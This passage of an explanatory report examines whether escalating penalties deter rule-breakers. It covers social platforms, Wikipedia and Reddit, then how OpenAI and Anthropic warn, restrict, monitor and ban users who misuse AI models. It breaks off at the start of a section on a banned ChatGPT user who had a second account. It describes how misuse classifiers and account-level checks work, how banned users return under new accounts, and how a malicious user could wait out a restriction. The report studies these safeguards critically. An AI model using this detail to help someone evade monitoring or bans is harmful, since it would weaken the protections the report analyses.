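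The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has also criticized the system. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld a permanent ban on an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist, but raised concerns about how Meta bans people. The Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* explains that Meta has one track for "egregious" violations, which lead to an immediate ban, and another for strikes, which can be "severe". The Board found the difference between the two words unclear and often contradictory. It was also troubled that Meta does not use temporary suspensions on Instagram. Escalating penalties can only deter people who know roughly what the next penalty is, and on these points Meta's users would have to guess.

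Expiry dates matter as much as the number of strikes, because they determine how often someone can break the rules without reaching the final penalty. By the count alone, a YouTube channel could receive about eight evenly spaced strikes a year and never have three within 90 days. If YouTube caught only half of the channel's violations, the channel could break the rules about sixteen times a year. A platform might tolerate this for crude jokes but not for the worst material, and all three companies can ban someone for a single severe violation without going through the earlier penalties.

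### Why a low repeat rate proves little

Xbox, YouTube and Meta have all cited low repeat rates as evidence that their penalties work. Xbox reported that fewer than 1% of players received a temporary suspension in 2022 and that only a third of those received a second, and concluded that players typically stop after one penalty. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, which introduced its current strikes system in 2019, reported that 94% of people who got a first strike never got a second. Bickert wrote that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days.

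These figures would look much the same if the penalties did nothing. Suppose a platform penalizes 1,000 people, of whom 700 would never have broken the rules again anyway. The other 300 carry on as before, 60 of them from new accounts that the platform does not link to the old ones. The platform catches 120 of the remaining 240. It could truthfully report that 88% of the people it penalized were not caught again, even though the penalty changed nobody's behavior and 30% are still breaking the rules.

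The Facebook study provides a comparison with people whose comments scored just below the threshold for automatic deletion and a warning. They averaged 0.23 violations over the next week, so at least 77% of them had none. Some had probably received a warning for other reasons, such as a user report. Meta's figure of nearly 80% covers 60 days instead of seven and a different mix of violations, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much a warning adds. But the Facebook result does show that a large majority can go a week without a violation even when the classifier doesn't trigger a deletion and warning.

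The figure also depends on the length of the follow-up. In both Roblox experiments, far fewer people still had a clean record after three weeks than after one. When YouTube says "never", it can only mean that the person has not been caught again so far, so someone who received a strike last month counts as a success until they are caught again.

Xbox (2024) reported that 88% of players with a strike under its new system had received no further penalty. The system was at most nine months old, so Xbox had hardly had time to observe the players who had received strikes most recently. In 2022, two-thirds of suspended players avoided a second suspension, but the difference between the two figures isn't good evidence that the new system worked better. The two groups may have had different amounts of time to reoffend, and Xbox moved all players to the new system at once, which left no comparison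 group.

Xbox had also shortened 44% of the suspensions that would previously have lasted at least three days. It took the low repeat rate as a sign that most players improve after one suspension, even a short one. That may be true, but the low rate doesn't show that short suspensions work as well as longer ones, and in the Roblox experiments they worked slightly worse.

YouTube's figures show how such comparisons can mislead. *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reports that after YouTube began giving a warning for the first violation, more than 80% of creators who received one never broke the rules again. The share who did violate again was therefore as much as 20% after a warning, up from 6% after a strike. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show that replacing the penalty with a warning increased reoffending, because the rules, the creators and YouTube's ability to catch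 violations may also have changed. The claim that the warnings work rests on the same kind of evidence.

A change in the rules can also improve a figure even if behaviour stays the same. By 2024, YouTube was telling creators that over 86% of those with a violation only got a warning. YouTube had once given each channel a single lifetime warning, but creators could now get a separate one for each policy. Someone could therefore break two different policies and still count among those who "only get a warning".

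Wrongful punishments also lower the repeat rate. Someone punished for a harmless joke did not break the rules and probably will not break them next month. A careless platform that punishes more innocent people could therefore report a lower reoffence rate than a careful one, unless it keeps wrongly punishing the same people. Users who leave in annoyance would also count as successes, even if most of what they posted was harmless.

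A high repeat rate also doesn't prove that a penalty failed. Many people in Roblox's second experiment reoffended after a three-day suspension, but more did after a one-day suspension. Measuring a penalty's effect requires comparing the repeat rates of similar people who received different treatment.

Companies can also report real improvements that have little to do with penalties. Xbox (2026), a summary of the company's latest transparency report, highlights a 90% drop in complaints about spam messages, which Xbox attributes to blocking unsolicited content before it reached players. Such blocking is more like a chatbot's refusal than a strike, because it works whether or not the sender learns anything.

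### Meta's course for removing a strike

Meta lets people remove their first strike by completing a short lesson on the rule they broke. The offer covers most violations but not the most serious ones, such as sexual exploitation or selling dangerous drugs, and people can use it once in 12 months. According to Meta's page for professional creators, a second violation within the year brings a warning that the creator can't remove.

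Many users take a course to remove a strike. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that in the three months to April 10, 2025, over 7.1 million Facebook users opened a notice about an eligible violation, 2.6 million started the course and 2.1 million finished it. On Instagram, 730,000 opened the notice, 340,000 started the course and 290,000 finished it. More than 80% of those who started the course on each platform finished it, but they made up only about 30% of the Facebook users who had opened the notice and about 40% of the Instagram users who had.

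Most people who started the course also answered a survey about what had happened. Nearly half of the Facebook respondents chose "I didn't know the rule", and more than a third chose "You misunderstood my post". These answers suggest that a lesson could help many of them, though people who want a strike removed have a reason to plead ignorance. If those who felt misunderstood were right, they needed the mistake corrected instead, and their good behaviour afterwards would not be evidence that the course worked.

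Take-up and completion do not show whether the course reduces reoffending. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* reported that people who removed their first strike became less likely to break the same policy again, but gave no figure. It also reported a 15% increase in people who felt they understood the rules better. No independent evaluation seems to have appeared.

Even a large difference in behavior between people who finished the course and people who didn't would be hard to interpret. People who take a course to clear their record probably care more about their accounts, and might have behaved better even without it. Meta could test whether the course works by offering it to a random half of eligible users and comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't.

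## Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites: what people do after a temporary ban

The repeat rates companies publish show only whether a platform caught someone again. Researchers can look more closely at Wikipedia, because its penalty records and editors' discussions are public. After a first suspension, nearly four in ten editors got another within six months, and three in ten stopped taking part in discussions. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, people wrote more after a suspension, but their answers got worse. Some people banned from Wikipedia opened a new account, often within days.

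### Wikipedia editors after a first block

Wikipedia's moderators, volunteers elected by other editors, can suspend an account, which Wikipedia calls blocking it. They block an account indefinitely if it exists only to cause trouble, and temporarily if they think it belongs to a useful editor who has misbehaved. A blocked editor can't change articles or join discussions but can still write on their own talk page to contest the block.

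Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil started with 72,332 blocked users. They kept those whose first block was for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit warring (repeatedly undoing other people's changes). They also required at least a month of activity and eight comments before the block. That left 6,026 people who had some stake in the community, few of them spammers or vandals.

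Moderators blocked 15.4% of these editors again within a week, 38.5% within six months, and 52% over the whole period covered by the records. Within six months of the first block, 30% wrote their last comment, a third of them during the block. The two groups can overlap, because an editor may get a second block and then leave. Depending on the overlap, roughly a third to a half of the editors stayed and avoided another block for six months.

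The six-month reoffending rate is almost certainly 38.5%, not the 18% that appears in the paper's introduction and that other researchers have repeated. A rate of 18% would mean about 1,085 reoffenders, but one of the paper's comparisons includes at least 1,639.

In any given month, editors who were blocked that month were much more likely to leave than editors who had been blocked earlier. The timing suggests that blocks drive some people away, although the quarrel that led to the block could also be why they left.

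### Active editors stayed but reoffended more

Editors who had been more active before a block were less likely to leave during it and more likely to be blocked again. Active editors have more opportunities to break a rule, so Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil matched each reoffender with an editor who had been at least as active after a first block but did not get a second. The reoffenders had still been more active than their matches before the first block. They had also spent more of their time in long exchanges with a few people, which may be a sign of ongoing disputes.

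The same traits distinguish editors who get a first block from those who never get one. These traits may therefore identify people who tend to get into trouble, rather than people on whom blocks have less effect.

Departure followed a different pattern. Among blocked editors, the less active ones left more often, but among editors without a block, those who left had been about as active as those who stayed. This would make sense if a block mainly drives away people with weak ties to the community.

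These findings are weak predictors of what an individual editor will do. A simple classifier using an editor's activity and time on Wikipedia correctly predicted whether a blocked editor would leave in 66% of cases, and whether they would be blocked again within six months in 61%. Guessing would have been right half the time.

### Whether the editor thought the block was fair

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that punishing people who are willing to comply uses up their goodwill. Researchers can examine this roughly on Wikipedia, because blocked editors argue their case in public. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied what editors wrote to moderators during a block. They used software to find apologies and confrontational questions, and a list of words such as "unjust" and "falsely" to find complaints of unfairness.

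Editors who apologized were less likely to be blocked again, while those who challenged the moderators were somewhat more likely to be. Editors who complained of unfairness also reoffended more, but that result was borderline and did not hold in a comparison of editors with similar activity and time on the site.

The clearest difference was that the 15% of blocked users whose block a moderator cut short reoffended much less than the others, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Since the length of a block otherwise made no visible difference, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that these users reoffended less because they felt somebody had listened.

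These findings are all correlations. Moderators shorten blocks mainly for editors who admit fault and convince them that it won't happen again. If moderators can judge sincerity, the editors they let off will reoffend less even if leniency has no effect. An apology may also come from someone who already intended to behave. Some of the editors with shortened blocks may have been innocent. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think this explains little, because Wikipedia's policy describes mistaken blocks as extremely rare, but that is the moderators' own assessment of their accuracy.

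A platform could get closer to an answer by assigning appeals to reviewers at random. Some people would then get a lenient reviewer and others a strict one, and any difference in the two groups' later behaviour would be due to the reviewer.

Research in other settings is consistent with this but not conclusive. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil cite a study of spouse assault in which offenders who felt that the authorities had treated them fairly reoffended less. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) summarizes earlier findings that people are more satisfied with an unfavourable decision if the procedure seems fair, and that fair treatment encourages them to stay active. But people who stay active may still break the rules, and on Wikipedia the most active editors reoffended more.

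### More answers, but worse ones, on Zhihu

A suspension may also change what people write even if they don't break the rules again. Zhang, Wei and colleagues studied this in *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation* (2026). Their abstract calls the site only "a major social media platform", but Purdue University's summary of the research, *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026), identifies it as Zhihu, which resembles Quora. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation* (2022), explains how the researchers built the comparison.

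Researchers followed 34,258 active users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu from September 2020 to January 2021. About a fifth received at least one temporary ban, lasting from a day to two weeks. Zhihu imposes these bans for breaking national law, unfriendly behaviour, spam advertising and other abuses, and displays them on the user's profile.

The earlier version used a difference-in-differences design. It compared the change in each suspended user's weekly number of answers after the first suspension with the change over the same weeks among users who were not suspended during the study period. The difference between these changes is the effect of the suspension, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers again found an increase when they repeated the analysis on a smaller sample, matched to make the two groups more alike.

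According to Purdue's summary, suspended users posted about 12.7 more answers than expected in the six weeks after a first ban. The average user in the sample wrote 0.63 answers a week, or fewer than four in six weeks, so 12.7 more would over quadruple that user's output. One of the main models in the earlier version implies an increase of 12.7 *per cent*, which for the average user would be about half an answer. Unless suspended users were far more prolific than the rest, the summary may have turned a percentage into a number of answers. There is better evidence that answers increased than there is for the size of the increase.

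Even the direction is somewhat uncertain, because people have to post something to get suspended. A user in a heated argument may post a lot before the suspension and carry on afterwards. The earlier version checked for this by estimating activity in the weeks before the first ban, and most of those estimates were close to what the design requires. But the estimate for two weeks before the ban was about as high as most of those after it, and too imprecise to rule out that a burst of activity had already begun.

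The answers were also about 26 words shorter on average, with more negative words, fewer numbers and fewer causal words such as "because". Purdue adds that they strayed from the questions. Zhang and colleagues explain this by reactance, the tendency to push back against restrictions on one's freedom. The increase in posting was no longer detectable after about seven weeks. The reaction was strongest after a first ban and much weaker by the third.

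These results can't show whether a suspension on Zhihu makes people more or less likely to break the rules again. The earlier version did not measure rule-breaking, and a bad answer doesn't necessarily violate the rules. The journal version adds a measure of how appropriate the content was, which is closer to measuring violations but is still not a reoffence rate.

By contrast, users whom Zhihu had recognized, with an "Excellent User" badge or by highlighting their answers, posted less after a suspension, and their posts were better and less often inappropriate. Purdue attributes this to recognized users feeling part of the group and taking the penalty as "tough love". They may also have more to lose, since another violation could threaten a reputation that took years to build.

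Purdue recommends that platforms recognize more users so that later penalties work better. But Zhihu gives its badges to people who write good answers, and they might have responded well to a suspension even without a badge.

In the earlier version of the study, people suspended for advertising or unfriendly behaviour increased their posting more than people suspended for other reasons. The estimate is implausibly large, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a short suspension restrains people who broke the rules on purpose.

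### Coming back under another name

Both studies followed accounts. If a blocked editor switched to a new account, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil would have counted that editor as having left. Similarly, Roblox would have missed violations on accounts it had not linked.

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied people who did come back. They started from Wikipedia's public record of sockpuppets, its term for accounts whose owner secretly runs at least one other. Moderators had identified these accounts with manual checks and automated tools and grouped them by owner. Within each group, Niverthi and colleagues paired a banned account with the next account its owner created after the ban. They used only the first pair from each group, 8,551 pairs in all, so that a few persistent evaders would not dominate the results.

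Half of the new accounts appeared within five days of the ban, though some owners waited many months. The typical new account lasted three and a half days before moderators banned it too, compared with 18 days for the original. It made six edits, compared with 15 for the original, but about twice as many per day. The owners often returned to the same pages and wrote in a similar way.

Evaders had also been more active before their first ban. Their original accounts had typically been active for 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for other banned accounts. Bans seem to work best against people who vandalize a page on impulse and might not have come back anyway.

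Niverthi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers for three tasks and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen non-evader. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Comparison group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban whether the person will return | Other banned accounts | 0.78 |
| Detect a returning person after three edits | Ordinary new accounts | 0.85 |
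| Detect a returning person once moderators have noticed misconduct | Other misbehaving accounts | 0.90 |

Once the researchers knew that an account belonged to an evader, they could usually find its predecessor. Given a list of about 50 banned accounts that included the predecessor, the classifier ranked it in the top five 99% of the time. In practice, a moderator would not know whether the predecessor was on the list.

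A detector that scores 0.85 can also flag far more honest newcomers than evaders, because evaders are rare among new accounts. Suppose a detector of about that quality catches 70% of evaders and wrongly flags 17% of honest newcomers. The test data had about 57 ordinary accounts for every evader, so the detector would flag roughly 14 honest newcomers for each evader it caught. Niverthi and colleagues therefore warn moderators not to penalize anyone on suspicion of ban evasion alone, and recommend such tools only as an aid to human judgement in egregious cases.

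The data include only evaders whom Wikipedia caught and who misbehaved again on a new account, so they exclude anyone who came back and edited constructively. Nobody knows how many Wikipedia evaders the data leave out. Niverthi and colleagues cite figures from Reddit, the discussion site, indicating that its moderators identified only 10% of evaders.

The study can identify only the evaders whom moderators caught, which affects nearly every number in it. The new accounts may have been short-lived because moderators catch careless evaders quickly, while others may carry on for years. Old and new accounts may resemble each other partly because moderators used resemblance to find them. The comparison group of "non-evaders" probably includes some evaders whom nobody noticed. The classifiers learned from cases that moderators had already solved, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they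 would find the rest.

### Four outcomes behind one reoffence rate

At least four different outcomes can lie behind a reoffence rate.

| What the person does | Effect on the recorded rate | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms: stays and keeps the rules | Lowers it | Continued activity without violations |
| Departs | Lowers it | No activity on any account |
| Stays but resents the penalty | Raises it only if the service catches new violations | A change in what the person writes |
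| Returns under another name | Lowers it, unless the service links the accounts | Account linkage |

In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums over hateful content without banning their members. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed regular users of 15 of the largest. Of these users, 15.6% stopped commenting anywhere on Reddit, compared with about 2% of regular users of three big forums that stayed open. Those who remained became 4.1% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic, though some of that increase may be ordinary fluctuation in how individuals write.

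Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, found that the most active users of the closed forums wrote about 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit afterwards. Users of those forums overall used about 20% fewer slurs in their other comments. So posting more after a sanction, as people did on Zhihu, isn't necessarily a sign of defiance. Reddit closed the forums but left people's accounts alone, which may have provoked less resentment than a personal penalty.

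People who leave one site may also move to another, which researchers call displacement. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner, moved after Reddit banned it outright.

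Right after the move, daily posts in the Trump community fell by 55% and active users by 65%. Posts in the incel community fell by 73%. Posting in the Trump community recovered over the next four months, perhaps because of the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd.

The Trump community also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the toxic share rose by 42%. Members the researchers could track by username also became more toxic, so milder members staying behind does not fully explain the increase. The incel community showed no clear change in toxicity. If the proportion of posts about the Trump community's targets stayed the same, a 55% drop in posts and a 42% rise in the toxic share would mean about a third fewer toxic posts about them at first.

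The communities shrank partly because Reddit had supplied them with newcomers and an audience. A person who misuses a chatbot needs neither, so they may lose much less by moving to another company's model.

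## OpenAI and Anthropic: how AI services escalate against a user

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn people who misuse their models and ban those who continue. Before a ban, they use timed suspensions less than social platforms do. More often, they leave the account open but slow the model down, monitor the account more closely or make the model refuse more requests. Neither company publishes how many violations lead to a ban. Neither appears to have published a reoffence rate either, so there is hardly any direct evidence on whether these steps reduce misuse.

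### OpenAI's API: a delay, a warning and a cut-off

Many people use OpenAI's models without an OpenAI account. They use a developer's app, which passes their requests to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. OpenAI can penalize the developer's account, which it calls an organization, or try to single out the end user behind a request.

OpenAI introduced its main ladder of API sanctions with GPT-5 in August 2025 and applies it to risky requests about biology and chemistry. The developer guide describing it is undated, but the guide's sample code uses GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from autumn 2026, so the rules are probably current.

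OpenAI uses classifiers to sort each of an organization's requests by risk. If the requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. The week gives a company time to find one abusive customer among thousands. A developer who is personally responsible for the misuse also gets the week, though OpenAI can still stop individual answers during it.

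OpenAI takes different steps against end users. A model's answer normally streams, meaning it appears piece by piece as the model produces it. When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it can hold the answer back until the request passes extra checks. If the request fails, the user sees none of the answer. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken the rules, it blocks them from its models. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual.

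That leaves little between a short delay and a permanent block, whereas Xbox has six lengths of suspension before its one-year maximum. Such quick escalation makes sense for biology, where a single answer could do great damage. But it also makes mistakes more serious, because OpenAI can't lift a block even if it later agrees that the block was wrong.

### How OpenAI tells one end user from another

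OpenAI needs the developer's help to block one end user. The developer can attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each request so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises making the code by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it the same way every time. OpenAI can then recognize a returning user without learning who they are.

Suppose an app has 10,000 users and one of them keeps asking for help with a dangerous pathogen. If the developer sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI can block only that person. Otherwise, OpenAI sees only a stream of requests from one organization, and its only lasting remedy is to cut off all 10,000 users. Developers therefore have a good reason to send identifiers, although OpenAI only recommends them. Even with identifiers, OpenAI can cut off the whole organization for repeated violations,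 so the developer also has a reason to watch its own customers.

OpenAI can connect a request with a user's record only if the developer sends the identifier with it. A developer who sends it with text requests must also send it with image requests and each time the app opens a live voice session. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID instead. A session ID identifies only a single visit, so blocking it has little effect after the visit ends.

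OpenAI also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. How much a ban hinders a user depends largely on how difficult or expensive it is to open a new account and how likely the developer is to recognize a returning user. Both are mostly up to the developer. OpenAI suggests requiring a login, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card lowers the risk further. If an app lets anyone register with a new email address, a user whom OpenAI has permanently blocked can easily return.

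The arrangement resembles Friedman and Resnick's proposal for an intermediary that certifies one pseudonym per person. Here the developer is the intermediary, but OpenAI does not require developers to check that each person has only one code. Two developers will also usually produce different codes for the same person, so a block in one app may not affect that person's use of another.

OpenAI sends warnings about a user's identifier to the developer, because it has no way to contact the user. If the developer doesn't pass the warning on, the user may not find out until they are blocked, so the warning can't teach them the rule or deter them.

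### A seven-day restriction for cybersecurity

OpenAI is more lenient about suspected hacking than about suspected misuse in biology. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, which cover models as recent as GPT-6 Cyber, a user whose suspicious activity passes a certain threshold loses access to the most capable cybersecurity models for seven days. The user can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access sooner. In biology, by contrast, an organization gets seven days' notice before it loses access.

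If the developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can restrict a single end user after a human review and warnings. Without them, it may restrict the whole organization, and it mentions no human review for that case. If an organization has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to judge the account by.

OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these detectors and that they sometimes flag legitimate security research. A short restriction limits the damage from such mistakes, but it also lets a real attacker return after a week. The Roblox experiments give little reason to expect that a suspension will change that attacker's behavior.

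### ChatGPT and Codex: slower answers and stricter refusals

People who use ChatGPT directly have accounts with OpenAI, so the company can warn them itself. Under its rules as of November 2026, OpenAI may warn a user, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. Continued violations after a warning can lead to closure, and some warnings include a deadline for fixing the problem. The rules don't specify a number of strikes, a standard suspension length or when warnings expire, so a ChatGPT user knows less about the next penalty than an Xbox player does.

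Some warnings also give little detail about the offence. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer of ordinary business software describes getting a warning for cyber abuse and appealing. The reply did not identify the request that triggered the warning, the rule at issue or what to avoid in future. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service can have the same problem. Nell (2025), in *OpenAI Access Blocked*, quotes an Azure message about a temporary block and asks what caused it and whether it would end automatically. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is. More detailed notices would help honest users correct their behaviour, but they could also show misusers what the detectors catch.

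OpenAI has also used a milder, account-level measure. In June 2026, it explained that if an account had recently made many biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems had flagged as risky, *every* request from that account could face extra checks. A user flagged several times for hacking questions might then wait longer for a response to a harmless request, such as one for a recipe. The checks applied to two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI planned to extend them to ChatGPT, so that flags in either product would affect both.

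These checks had no fixed length. New risky activity extended them, and they ended once the activity had subsided and the temporary period was over. Users who didn't want to wait for a slower response could retry a request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model without this check. OpenAI stressed that a notice about extra checks did not mean it had found a violation.

By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only checks on particular requests and no longer mentioned account-level checks. OpenAI may have dropped the account-level checks or stopped describing them.

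Later documents still describe penalties based on an account's history. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra would refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. For those users, the company also gave its monitoring systems more context so that they can detect abuse that isn't visible in a single conversation.

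OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists what can happen to an account that crosses a risk threshold. After an automated review, and sometimes a manual one, OpenAI may add monitoring, block more of the model's answers, invite the user to apply for a special access programme, or withdraw its most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. In more serious cases it may suspend or ban the account. OpenAI chooses among these measures according to the product and the circumstances, so a user does not necessarily go through all of them.

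Unlike the long posting blocks that Bickert criticized at Facebook, these intermediate measures keep the account in use, so the company can keep gathering evidence. The user also has less reason to open another account than someone who has lost all access.

OpenAI skips lesser sanctions for the most serious violations. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) declares a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in violence. Trained reviewers assess a flagged conversation together with the user's behaviour over time. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to remove the user's access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

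### Anthropic: warnings, sensitive filters and bans

Anthropic's sanctions escalate in a similar way, but the company has published less about when it moves from one step to the next. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025), when a classifier detects possible misuse, Anthropic can add instructions to the conversation that steer Claude away from a harmful answer, or in a few cases it can stop Claude from answering. Investigators also look for patterns of violations, which can lead to a warning or, in severe cases, loss of the account.

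Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic has a model summarize individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse on the account. For example, hundreds of similar political posts suggest an influence campaign, even though each one may look harmless.

The most distinctive step is a temporary increase in filter sensitivity. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, an undated help page, the company may make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and may return them to normal after a period with few or no violations. Greater sensitivity catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent requests, so Anthropic limits the extra mistaken blocks to users with a record of violations. Unlike a strike with a fixed expiry date, the measure ends only if the user's behaviour improves or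 appears to improve.

Anthropic also warns users directly when it believes that their prompts violate its policy. For API customers, it bases warnings on thresholds of violating activity across the entire account. If these thresholds are simple counts, ten users of an app who each send one bad request would bring its developer as close to a warning as one user who sends ten. Anthropic has not published the thresholds or explained how it counts violations.

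Repeated violations can lead to a ban. A banned user can still log in to appeal, export data or delete the account, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic can also put an organization on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing.

Since August 2025, some Claude models have also been able to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. The user can't continue that conversation but can open another immediately. Ending a conversation is therefore closer to a refusal than a suspension, and it affects later conversations only if Anthropic records it against the account.

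The main measures differ most in whom they affect and how they end.

| Measure | Who is affected | How long it lasts | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: organization cut-off | All of a developer's users | No end date published | None described |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: identifier block | One end user of one developer | Permanent | None at present |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity restriction | One end user or the whole organization | Seven days | Expiry, or earlier through support |
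| OpenAI, account-level checks (June 2026) | One account, which gets slower answers | Depends on recent activity | Less risky activity |
| Anthropic, enhanced filters | One user, who gets more blocked answers | Not published | Few or no violations for a period |
| Closure or ban at either company | One account, sometimes others of the same user at OpenAI | No end date | Appeal |

### Trusted access for verified professionals

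Stricter filters are a serious problem for people whose jobs involve dangerous subjects. A security researcher may need to attack a system to find out whether it is safe, and a virologist may need to grow a virus. Both companies therefore run trusted-access programmes, in which they verify professionals and relax some safeguards for them.

OpenAI announced its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Under the standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw). With Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower level, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on an organization's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in another test, which included activity outside the programme's intended scope.

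Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue users face fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if their organization also has approval for the higher level, Daybreak Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, but they can still get fewer refusals from some other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three levels of access. Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations for work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks and developing exploits, with up to 75 approved users per organization. Specialized Access, for up to 25, covers testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Applicants must prove their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Some activities, including extortion, are forbidden at every level.

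Anthropic can narrow or withdraw trusted access at any time, so an approved user has more to lose than an ordinary one. The approval is also harder to replace than an email address, because it depends on a verified person or business. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, newcomers pay their dues by working with a more restricted model until they have established who they are. An impostor or someone using a stolen account could get a much more helpful model, which is one reason Anthropic also requires approved organizations to have security measures such as multi-factor authentication.

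### A tester and a thief

A hospital hires a small security firm to test its patient website, and a thief wants to steal records from the same site. Both the firm's tester and the thief ask an AI model to look for weaknesses in the login code, and then to write an exploit for one of them. The model can't distinguish the tester from the thief from these requests alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could serve either purpose.

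The tester and the thief may therefore collect the same flags and face the same extra checks and stricter refusals. If they use the OpenAI API, both may lose access to the model for a week. More flags of the same kind do little to distinguish them, because the tester's ordinary work triggers those flags too. Their later requests may differ, however. The tester might ask for help with a report and a fix, while the thief might ask how to copy the records without setting off an alarm.

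The tester can also appeal or apply for trusted access. Anthropic requires Red Team Access for exploit development. It aims to decide on applications within two weeks but currently takes longer. Because the work is for a client, the tester's firm then needs a separate approval, which takes about another week. An honest tester could therefore wait at least three weeks for permission, while OpenAI's restriction for suspicious activity lasts only one week. The thief can't honestly show that the hospital authorized the work, but can wait for the restriction to expire.

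A hypothetical example shows why verification is still useful. Suppose 1,000 people ask for exploits, 20 of them malicious. The service restricts 80% of the malicious users and 60% of the honest ones for suspicious activity. That is 16 malicious users and 588 honest ones, so fewer than 3% of the people it restricts are malicious.

Now suppose the service first approves 90% of the honest users for trusted access, and mistakenly approves one of the malicious ones. That leaves 98 honest and 19 malicious users under the ordinary rules. If the same percentages of each group trigger a restriction, the restriction affects about 59 honest users and 15 malicious ones, so one in five penalties is now deserved. The service can be much tougher on the remaining group. But the malicious user it approved now has a more capable tool, and the improvement may not be worth it if that person is skilled enough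 to do great damage.

### Little evidence on whether the steps work

OpenAI's published figures mostly describe how its models respond to test requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers on biology in its more restrictive mode. These results suggest that stricter refusals can limit what a misuser gets, even if they don't deter the misuser. They don't show whether people who are refused give up, keep trying or go elsewhere.

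The stricter mode may also add little for the most obvious requests. In OpenAI's test, Astra's standard safeguards already let through only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, so the stricter mode could block few more. It could have a larger effect on ambiguous requests that OpenAI normally permits, but honest professionals are also most likely to make those requests.

Counts of banned accounts don't show what the banned people did next. The best available evidence still comes from the Facebook and Roblox studies, but most of the people in them were ordinary users who had insulted someone or lost their temper. A person planning a cyberattack may respond to sanctions quite differently.

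OpenAI and Anthropic could learn more about the effects of their sanctions without withholding protection from anyone. For example, they could randomly vary whether a warning names the rule, or whether a cybersecurity restriction lasts seven days or fourteen. They could also measure the results better than Roblox, which depended on reports from other players, because they can count both refused and successful attempts at misuse. The count would still miss people who disguised their requests, used unlinked accounts or moved to another company's model.

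## Tumbler Ridge: a banned ChatGPT user with a second account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had decided not to tell the police. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack.

### From the ban to the attack

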